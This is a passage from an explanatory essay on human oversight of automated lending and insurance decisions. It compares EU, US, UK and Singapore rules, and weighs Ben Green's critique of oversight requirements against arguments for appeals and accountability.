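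| Other rules on the decision | Contract and general data protection law | UCP 600, contract and sanctions law | The insurance contract and insurance supervision |

Because the law treats people and companies differently, the carpenter would lose most of this protection if she turned her business into a one-person company, even though her records would be just as thin and she would depend on the money just as much. Human review may be most useful for companies like hers, as the slider experiment suggested, but the law lets lenders and insurers automate decisions about them.

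A trade finance bank may still have a high-risk system without realising it. Annex III also covers software that allocates work based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that evaluates workers' performance. A system that assigns fraud alerts to analysts based on their past mistakes may well count, even though the model that detects the fraud doesn't. From December 2027, the bank would have to tell the analysts and their representatives before using such a system, and assign somebody to oversee it.

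### Supervisors' rules on models

Financial supervisors, by contrast, care about models because a bad one can cause large losses. Their expectations can therefore cover models that assess companies as well as individuals, but these expectations are mostly guidance.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two US federal banking agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced the main US guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models among the other documents withdrawn.

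The new guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by objective experts with enough independence and influence to get it changed. These experts examine the model as a whole rather than individual loans. If a credit officer repeatedly overrules wrong scores but nobody tells the people who maintain the model, it will keep making the same mistake. The guidance also recommends using quantitative outcomes to test expert judgement built into a model's design. A bank could sensibly test its reviewers' overrides in the same way.

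The American guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and rule-based programs that don't rely on statistical, economic or financial theory. In the Korean document-checking system described earlier, a language model turns the letter of credit into checks and a conventional program carries them out. An American bank using this system could find that neither half counts as a model under the guidance. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools, but give no detail on what those should be.

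Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its principles for model risk in 2023 in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The regulator expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for its model risk framework, and to control and document adjustments to model output, including overrides. Britain's binding rules on automated decisions about individuals come from data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

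Singapore has the newest and broadest guidance of the three. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that institutions should meet the expectations in two phases, from October 2027 and by October 2028.

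The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects human oversight, among other controls, in proportion to the risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that using AI for credit decisions and insurance underwriting needs stricter scrutiny than using it to draft emails. Institutions remain accountable for AI they buy from others. Breaching MAS guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but it can affect how MAS assesses an institution.

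These guidelines therefore cover a Singaporean insurer that sets limits on corporate buyers, while the AI Act's oversight duties don't apply to the same decision in the EU. Unlike the EU's duties, though, Singapore's guidelines aren't binding. Suppliers that set credit limits for their own buyers usually fall outside all of this guidance because they aren't financial institutions.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

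Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people for tasks the evidence suggests people can't do, such as noticing a model's mistakes and correcting its biases. Yet he found that the policies make faulty models seem acceptable, because officials can point to a person who is supposedly keeping watch.

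Oversight also shifts blame onto the reviewer. Suppose a lender buys a model that is wrong on 5% of applications, and the reviewer with 72 seconds per case corrects 40% of its errors. Of the 20 wrong recommendations she sees each day, 12 become final decisions in her name. The developer can say the model only advised, and the lender can say an employee made the decision, so she is the easiest person to blame, even though she chose neither the model nor her caseload.

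A practitioner interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a person is looking at it.

Green wants to shift responsibility to institutions. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

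Green was writing about governments. His first claim is too general for lending, because the suppliers with the slider and the microloan evaluators both appear to have improved on a model's advice. His point about evidence still applies to lenders. A lender that cites human review as a safeguard should know how many errors its reviewers correct and how many they introduce, and a supervisor could reasonably ask for those figures.

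### Accountability and appeal

One reply to Green is that review has purposes besides accuracy. An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know why, to correct a mistake and to have somebody answer for the decision. A process can provide these even if it makes as many errors as the model alone. Refusing someone because of another person's debts, and giving them no way to point this out, would be unfair however rarely it happened.

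Appeals may also improve accuracy, because reviewers see a higher share of wrong decisions. If 100 of the 1,000 rejected sole traders appeal, including 30 of the 50 who were wrongly rejected, a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones would correct 18 errors and add 3.5. That would leave 35.5 errors, compared with 67.5 in the first section's example, where the reviewer checked all 1,000 cases.

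This works only if people who were wrongly rejected are more likely to appeal. If 5 of the 100 appeals were justified, the same reviewer would correct 3 errors and introduce nearly 5 new ones. Appeals also don't catch bad loans that the model approved, since no borrower will contest those. Some people with good grounds for appeal won't know they have them.

The accountability argument is a strong reason to provide a right to an explanation and an appeal, and to make a senior person responsible for the model. It is a much weaker reason to have a junior employee approve every decision. Recording that employee's name on each file does not make anyone more accountable if the employee had neither the time nor the power to decide otherwise.
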